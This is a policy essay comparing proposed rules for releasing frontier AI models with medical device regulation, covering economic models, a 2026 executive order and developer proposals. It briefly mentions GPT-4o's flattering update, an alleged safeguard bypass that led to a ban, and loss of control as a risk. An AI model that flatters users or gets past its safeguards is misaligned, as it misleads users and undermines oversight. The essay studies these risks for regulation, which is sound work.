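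This partly supports the Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel*, which shields makers of devices with premarket approval from many lawsuits. The ruling is broader than the model would justify, because it applies whether or not a device brings large benefits to others.

Lenient approval is meant to keep developers testing. The argument seems to favour leniency for AI, since competition keeps prices low and many people use the models free of charge. But a government can also pay for tests or run them itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, and Henry and colleagues acknowledge that subsidies for testing would weaken the case for leniency. Their model also has no limited release, because a product is either on the market or off it.

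### Optimistic developers

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a model that includes a limited release. The developer can give an AI system to part of the population in a first period, and the results may show how harmful it is before a decision about everyone else in a second period. The chance of learning this rises with the number of users, but each additional user adds less. In one version of the formula, if a million users are enough to be certain of learning, 250,000 users give a 50 per cent chance and 10,000 give a 10 per cent chance.

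The developer is more optimistic about harm than the rest of society, perhaps sincerely, and this undermines liability as a deterrent. Suppose a release is worth $50 million to the developer but might cause $1 billion of damage, which the developer would have to pay for. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 10 per cent and expects a bill of $100 million. The developer puts it at 1 per cent, expects a bill of $10 million, and releases the system. Charging the developer in advance could correct this only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, because a more optimistic developer would have to be charged more. If the charge depended on the developer's stated beliefs, it could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

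Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can avoid the problem by controlling the number of users directly. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone, the regulator lets the developer release the system in full. Otherwise it caps the number of users in the first period, looks at the results, and approves or withdraws the system. This gives the best possible result in the paper's model, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The approach also works when a developer could not afford to pay for a disaster. The paper cites Project Glasswing as a limited release of this kind, although Anthropic, not a regulator, chose to begin that way.

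The cap matters even more if users ignore harm to themselves. In the basic model, people pay less for a system they expect to hurt them, which restrains the developer. If they ignore the harm, they pay the full price and the restraint disappears. GPT-4o's flattery is a plausible example of harm that users ignore.

"Best possible" means best according to the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the same rules will keep a useful system from most of the population. The model also assumes that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users and that the first release has a fair chance of revealing it. If a flaw causes one disaster a week for every billion users, the first release would probably not reveal it, and the regulator might take the absence of incidents as evidence that the system is safe.

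### Who should look for harm?

Neither model settles whether the maker or the regulator should investigate. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and looking for its harms. The more it devotes to looking for harms, the less likely it is to finish the product. The regulator can investigate only after the product enters the market. It can fine the firm if it has proof of harm, and may be able to ban the product without proof.

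Ideally, the regulator or the firm, whichever can investigate more easily, should do most of the investigating. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that this is the regulator in aerospace, where methods for assessing harm are well established, and the firm for digital platforms, which regulators find hard to understand. Frontier AI looks more like digital platforms, because the developer has the model, the usage logs and most of the people who know how it works. But in Figueroa and colleagues' model, it is never efficient to put the whole burden of proof on the firm, because a regulator should still investigate when the firm finds nothing.

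Rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently give the firm no reason to investigate whether its product is harmful. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a firm that discovers harm is fined. If the regulator bans such products, the firm could investigate to escape the ban, but the fines needed to make the regulator investigate properly would take all the firm's profit.

The remedy is to accept some inefficiency by the regulator, which needs the power to ban a product without proof. Fines must also be low enough that the firm gains by coming forward. In numerical examples with a product worth 2 units to society, this remedy was worthwhile only when expected harm was about 1.65 or more. The firm then spent roughly 40 per cent of its resources on looking for harm. When expected harm was 1.5 or less, it was better to leave the investigation to the regulator.

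Competition can make this better or worse. In another example, a firm with no competitor spent 47.5 per cent of its resources looking for harm. When two firms competed and the one that spent more on development was very likely to win, neither spent anything on looking for harm. When luck played a larger part, each spent 29 per cent, and together they had a 50 per cent chance of finding it. AI developers that believe a lead of a few weeks will decide the market are closer to the case in which neither firm looked for harm.

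This model's assumptions limit how far it applies to AI. It assumes that firms cannot easily modify their products, so the regulator has to choose between a ban and a fine, whereas an AI developer can often repair a hosted model. For simplicity, it also assumes that the product does no harm while the regulator investigates, which removes the main drawback of learning after release. Finally, it assumes that firms publish whatever they find, which Philips did not do.

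The three papers disagree most about making firms pay for harm. Henry and colleagues worry that full liability discourages useful products. Guerreiro and colleagues worry that it will not stop an optimistic developer, and Figueroa and colleagues worry that fines discourage firms from looking for harm. Each result follows from its assumptions, so its relevance depends on how well they fit frontier AI. Frontier developers do look for harms, often without a legal duty, which suggests that they respond to reputation or concern about the risks as well as to fines. Optimism seems a more realistic worry, as when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

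In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) also consider the cost of reversing a decision. They assume that a regulator can learn an activity's effects only by allowing it. The regulator should then forbid the activity only if it expects more harm than good and reversal would cost too much. If reversal would cost little, even an activity expected to do more harm than good can be worth trying. This gives firms a reason to make reversal expensive. The paper's example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp and then began to integrate it with its own platform, making a break-up more expensive. An AI developer could similarly encourage hospitals and government offices to depend on a model before anyone knows its faults.

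### Where AI differs from devices

Going back to the expected-harm formula, AI models differ from devices in six ways that affect how long it is worth waiting.

**Speed of spread.** About 93,000 people received DePuy's ASR hip in seven years, or some 250 a week. Because sales were slow, the hip had an unplanned staged release. OpenAI's flattering update reached a product with 500 million users in two days. An AI developer that wants a slow start has to limit the rollout deliberately.

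**Ease of correction.** A class I device recall takes about 74 weeks from start to completion, while a developer can replace a hosted model in a day. If someone notices the fault after ten weeks, faster correction cuts total exposure from 84 weeks to about ten. If noticing takes eleven years, as it did with Philips's foam, faster correction cuts exposure by only about 11 per cent. Easy correction therefore favours early release mainly for faults that people notice quickly.

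Attackers look for weaknesses in AI models and share what they find, so the rate of harm can rise suddenly, whereas a hip implant does not wear out faster when people learn of its weakness. The rule of three is falsely reassuring in this case because it assumes a constant rate. A limited release to trusted users is also a poor test of misuse, because it leaves out the people most likely to attempt it.

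A frontier model has no single intended use, so only some of its early users test any given use. If one in 100 of a million early users asks about medicines, only 10,000 have tested the model's advice about medicines. If none of those 10,000 is harmed, the rate of harm could still be three per 10,000. The developer would have to repeat this calculation for each important use, including uses that nobody has thought of yet.

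**Everyone who uses the same version of an AI model gets the same flaws.** A manufacturing fault, by contrast, may affect only some batches of a device, as Abbott says of its glucose sensors. Sharing a flaw need not change the average harm, but it makes widespread failure more likely. Suppose ten hospitals use ten unrelated systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. The chance that all ten are flawed is one in 10 billion. If all the hospitals use the same model, the chance is one in ten, and they may have no working alternative to switch to, although a single repair would also reach all of them.

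The case for waiting is stronger when harm cannot be undone. Unlike a faulty implant, an open-weight model can go on spreading after its developer has found a dangerous flaw. There is then no clear limit on how long a fix could take, so even an unlikely flaw can justify a long wait before release. A limited release doesn't help if one of the first users can copy the parameters and pass them on.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that when a release cannot be reversed, the regulator should allow it in full if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm and forbid it otherwise. This rule does not account for the option of learning more before deciding. A developer can usually test an unreleased model further, or release a hosted version first and publish the parameters later. If these steps have a good chance of revealing a serious flaw and the delay would do little harm, waiting is worthwhile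 even when the expected benefits are already slightly larger than the expected harm.

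## What balance do the proposed release rules strike?

In the United States, frontier developers mostly decide for themselves how much evidence to gather before releasing a model. Proposed rules range from asking developers only to correct what goes wrong to forbidding release until a government agency approves. The proposals differ most in who judges the evidence and what happens when that reviewer objects or runs out of time.

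### Releasing and correcting

Iterative deployment requires the least before release. OpenAI, its best-known advocate, has argued for years that no laboratory can predict every way people will use or abuse a model, so some faults will show up only in use. If each version is only slightly more capable than the last, those faults should be fairly small, and the developer can fix them before releasing the next version. Releasing models in small steps also gives schools, employers and governments time to adjust.

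Before release, the developer runs the tests its own safety policy requires. Afterwards, it monitors how people use the model and changes the model when something goes wrong. State incident-reporting laws add little because they cover only extreme events.

The device record gives this approach some support. St. Jude's heart leads with better insulation reached patients sooner because the company did not need a full trial for every change. But Grennan and Town found no sign that European doctors learned anything about stents from ordinary use, probably because nobody recorded how the patients fared. A developer that releases a model and measures only clicks could learn just as little from its use. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because users could see it, but a slight decline in the quality of medical advice would have been much harder to spot.

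Releasing a model is also a poor way to discover how it can be misused, because attackers learn at the same time as the developer. The steps between versions are also not always small. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that models could barely write code only a few years before Claude Mythos Preview began finding serious flaws in major software. If Anthropic had put that model on general sale to learn about its risks from use, some of the first evidence would have come from break-ins.

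OpenAI no longer proposes to rely on iterative deployment alone. Its plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would add a compulsory government test, provided the test does not discourage the "beneficial process of iterative deployment".

### Thirty days for the government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It called for a voluntary scheme for models that are unusually good at attacking computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to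 strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the limited release to partners, though press reports often describe it as a wait before public release.

The order expressly creates no power to license models. Its scheme covers only computer security, which leaves out risks such as biological weapons and bad medical advice, and it does not include monitoring of a model after release. A separate part of the order sets up a clearinghouse for the government and companies to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse would help against attackers using any model, including an open-weight one.

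Industry's main objection was delay. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Ninety days is slightly longer than the twelve weeks between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so a developer working at that pace would have finished its next model before it could release the last one. Thirty days is about a third of that interval, and a developer already planning a limited release can use part of the time to prepare for it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

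Outsiders cannot judge the details of the scheme because the White House has kept them secret. An official said in August that the framework was final (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to review it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and the public did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

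This secrecy favours large firms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. The FDA, by contrast, set public criteria when it authorised Dexcom's glucose sensor, which let Abbott and others bring competing sensors to market. The government has good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since they could help attackers and developers could train their models to pass them. But it could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the consequences of a bad result.

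Events soon cast doubt on whether the scheme was voluntary. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an alleged way to bypass their safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, saying it had no other way to comply. Two days earlier, the company had published a proposal to give the government power to block dangerous models. In a statement carried by WDIV (2026), it repeated that the government should have this power, under a transparent and fair process set by law, and said that the government's action did not meet that standard.

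The government let the models return after working with Anthropic on their security. Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The general release followed on 9 July.

Critics on the right and left both conclude that the scheme is compulsory in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it involuntary preapproval. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly favour one company or party. It recommends that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Just Security argues that an openly compulsory permit would need a basis in statute,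 and the order does not cite one.

The FDA also relies more on pressure than on orders, but the law sets out when it can order a recall and entitles the manufacturer to a hearing. The government's power over AI releases is stronger than the order's wording suggests and much less predictable than the FDA's.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises another objection, that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell rival models abroad. The size of this effect depends on the kind of restriction. If the government holds each new version for two weeks while the developer works on the next, the delay for American users stays at two weeks and does not grow with each release. A sudden ban on foreign users is more damaging, because a bank in Frankfurt or Seoul may decide never again to depend on a model that Washington can switch off overnight.

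The administration has since added a task force to the scheme. The Super Intelligence Force began work in October on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force is meant to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, and that it may let industry leaders set up a body to write their own safety and security standards. Such a body could draw on expertise that the government lacks, but the companies writing the standards would benefit if smaller rivals found them hard to meet.

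### A compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI published its plan on the day Trump signed the order. The plan has no legal force, but OpenAI has kept promoting it. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the state laws in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a national standard.

Under the plan, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test the models' abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block their release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Later versions would need another evaluation only if they crossed a set threshold.

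After release, developers would report critical incidents, and an independent auditor would check once a year that they were following the rules. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants civilian scientists in charge, whereas the White House chose the NSA.

Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through the plan clause by clause in a commentary with the same title. Her central criticism is that the "mandatory" test is close to advisory. She thinks publicity beforehand and liability afterwards could work for most risks, but they are the weakest part of the plan for a catastrophe, since a lawsuit cannot undo it.

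Stents provide some evidence for her view of ordinary risks. European doctors turned away from the CoStar stent once its poor American trial results came out. Publishing a bad result can therefore work without a veto when the buyers are experts who can easily switch. It works less well when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. A software company may buy a model that is excellent at finding security flaws, but a hospital that someone attacks with that model has no say in the purchase.

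Khan also objects to the deadline because an overworked evaluator would let models through untested. Suppose that five frontier developers, roughly the number she counts, each release a covered model every twelve weeks. CAISI would receive about 22 models a year. If its team spent four weeks on each, it could evaluate 13, and the other nine would be released without evaluation. OpenAI's thresholds would reduce the number of models CAISI has to evaluate, to 11 a year if they exempted every second version.

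The worry is realistic, because the understaffed FDA often misses its own target for closing recalls. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, or matching CAISI's funding to its workload. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects expert staff to be harder to get than computing power.

According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models in advance, the 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

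CAISI would also need tests that do not yet exist. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how close AI is to improving itself without human help, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop such measures with the developers. Khan warns that whoever designs the measure decides what counts as dangerous, so the largest firms could in effect write the rules. The government needs their expertise, but it can publish the methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final decision. Khan also asks why OpenAI wants a new industry of private assessors when there are few enough developers for government staff to do the assessments.

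The order in which Congress acts also matters. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, California's SB 53 would lapse with nothing effective to replace it.

### Release with conditions

A regulator can also let a developer release a model on conditions that tighten or relax as evidence comes in. It could limit access at first, make permission depend on later data, and agree in advance which updates need no new review.

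Economists have made a theoretical case for a capped first release, and GPT-5.6 is a practical example. Its limited stage lasted 13 days, which is long enough to find a common fault if the group of users is large and someone is counting faults. But use by a small group of vetted companies shows little about how a teenager or a criminal would use the model.

Lee and colleagues' idea of a clearance that lapses without confirming data would give device makers a strong reason to finish their studies. For a frontier model, however, a lapse that applied to a single version would have little effect, because the developer would probably have replaced that version before the deadline. A better rule would require the developer to deliver its study of one model before releasing the next.

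Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), if a developer failed to publish a required safety document or independent evaluation, a government agency could seek to stop it from deploying further covered models until it corrected the failure. The agency could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use.

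The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would have to publish an overall risk report at least every six months, and a system card whenever a new model was materially more dangerous or less well protected than earlier ones. An independent evaluator would review the unredacted risk reports and have access to the developer's most capable models.

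Anthropic suggests several ways to limit the agency's power. The agency could be required to go to court, act only on violations listed in the law, and hold equally capable models to the same standard. These limits would have made it harder to shut down Fable 5 for reasons the government did not specify. They would also slow the response to a real emergency, so Anthropic suggests temporary measures that expire unless a court confirms them. Anthropic is proposing rules that would apply to itself and its competitors, but a revenue threshold would exempt the smallest firms.

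The choice of evaluator is a weak point. European device makers can pick which private body certifies their product, and AI developers might likewise look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic proposes that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would be better than ratings alone, because an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to please the company that chooses it.

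For updates, a regulator could adopt the device system's change plans, which set the permitted changes and pass marks in advance. A plan might let a frontier developer make a model cheaper to run or better at Hindi without further review, as long as the model's scores on hacking and biology tests stay within set limits. Weakening safeguards or giving the model new tools would require a new assessment. The developer would have to compare each update with the last fully assessed version. Such plans work less well for frontier models than for tumour detectors, because developers often discover what a new model can do only after training it.

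### Approval before release

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, suggested that developers might have to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do. The June order ruled this out for now. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order still began building the government test a mandatory scheme would need, one that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

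*Certified Safe* describes a full scheme, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computation. It would submit the model's details, a timetable, its security measures, and an estimate of how the model's abilities would develop. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would design an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures had to continue.

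The proposal cites the safety of American airlines, which had only two deaths from 2010 to the time of writing despite more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the MAX as a modification of a much older design, so its approval process did not prevent the kind of gradual change that also caused problems with hip implants.

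Premarket approval for devices, the closest equivalent, has a mixed record. About a third of the devices that Mooghali and colleagues followed later had a serious recall, and the FDA kept up with frequent device changes only by requiring little evidence for most of them. An agency that fully reviewed every AI update would soon have a long backlog, but if it approved most updates with little review, it would be relying on tests of earlier models.

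But recall figures don't count the dangerous devices that approval kept off the market, and Grennan and Town found that good information about stents was worth a long wait. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, similarly concluded from the FDA's example that approval forces firms to produce information they would otherwise have little reason to gather.

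Weak tests do more damage when a regulator can refuse permission. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models but also fails 20 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, a regulator relying on this test would block eight dangerous ones and 18 safe ones, and would certify the other two dangerous ones. When the evaluator only publishes its findings, a doubtful result can lead to more testing without stopping the release. *Certified Safe* identifies five main problems, including the lack of a clear list of requirements and the lack of reliable experiments to check them. It recommends that policymakers start specifying the requirements early, and that agencies, companies and researchers improve the tests.

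In 2024, Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, and Carson Ezell raised more basic doubts. They argued that the product to be approved is hard to define, since one model can become part of many systems, and that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms. Responsibility is also spread among several companies. These objections count against simply copying drug approval, but they are weaker against a narrow rule about one dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, because the product can then be the model itself and the harm is at least clear.

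Requiring approval from every developer would burden small firms most. *Certified Safe* limits the requirement to models that use a great deal of computation, which only a few companies can afford. But computation is a rough guide to danger, so the threshold could cover harmless models, and Anthropic expects that developers may need less computation over time to train a dangerous one.

For open-weight models, approval has one clear advantage, since it comes before anyone can download a copy. An evaluator without a veto can only warn, and incident reports are of little use when the developer cannot see how people use the model. But an American agency cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's parameters online. It could require hosting companies or government contractors to avoid unapproved models, and OpenAI proposes a ban of this kind for federal agencies. Such rules would protect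 the users they cover from unreliable models, but would not stop criminals from downloading and using them.

### Models that stay inside the company

Release rules do not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. Such a model can still do harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Strict release rules could add to this risk, because a developer waiting for permission to release a model has more time to use it internally to build the next one.

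The proposals cover unreleased models to different degrees. Under the June order, a developer can consult the government about an unfinished model, but the scheme doesn't apply to a model the developer never plans to share. OpenAI would have certified assessors periodically examine highly capable internal models, but its rule on incident reports refers to "deployed models", which might not cover an accident during testing. Anthropic's risk reports would cover any internal model substantially riskier than those the developer offers to customers. *Certified Safe* goes furthest, because it would involve the regulator before training begins, but it lists secret internal use as a main way for developers to break the rules.

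Lawmakers and campaigners have begun to address internal use directly. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies tell the government how AI helps them develop new models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's November proposals include independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and that a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, treats self-improving AI as a new category of catastrophic risk.

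The Philips case supports using monitors, since the best early evidence about the foam was in the company's own files. A report every six months would come too late for some AI models, since a company could train a model, use it and replace it between two reports. OpenAI already requires a written safety argument before its staff can use a new model. A regulator could ask for a copy on the same day. Sending it would take the company almost no extra work and would give an inspector somewhere to start.

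### The options compared

The ratings below assume that developers comply with the rules. For conditional release, they also assume that developers test for dangerous abilities before the first stage.

| Option | Detects common harms | Prevents rare severe harms | Works for open weights | Keeps pace with frequent updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative deployment with correction | Yes, if somebody measures what happens to users | Poorly, because the harm comes first | No | Yes |
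| Voluntary early access for government | No, because the tests cover only hacking | Partly, for cyberattacks | Only if the developer volunteers before publishing | Mostly, if reviews stay within 30 days |
| Mandatory evaluation without a veto | Partly, through tests and incident reports | Partly, because the developer can ignore a warning | Can warn before publication, but has little effect afterwards | Only if the evaluator has enough staff |
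| Conditional release | Yes, if the first stage is large and varied | Better, but a limited release will not reveal them | Yes, if a hosted stage comes first | Yes, for changes agreed in advance |
| Approval before release | Partly, because tests miss faults that appear in use | Best, if the tests are sound | Yes for domestic developers, no for foreign ones | Poorly, unless most updates skip full review |
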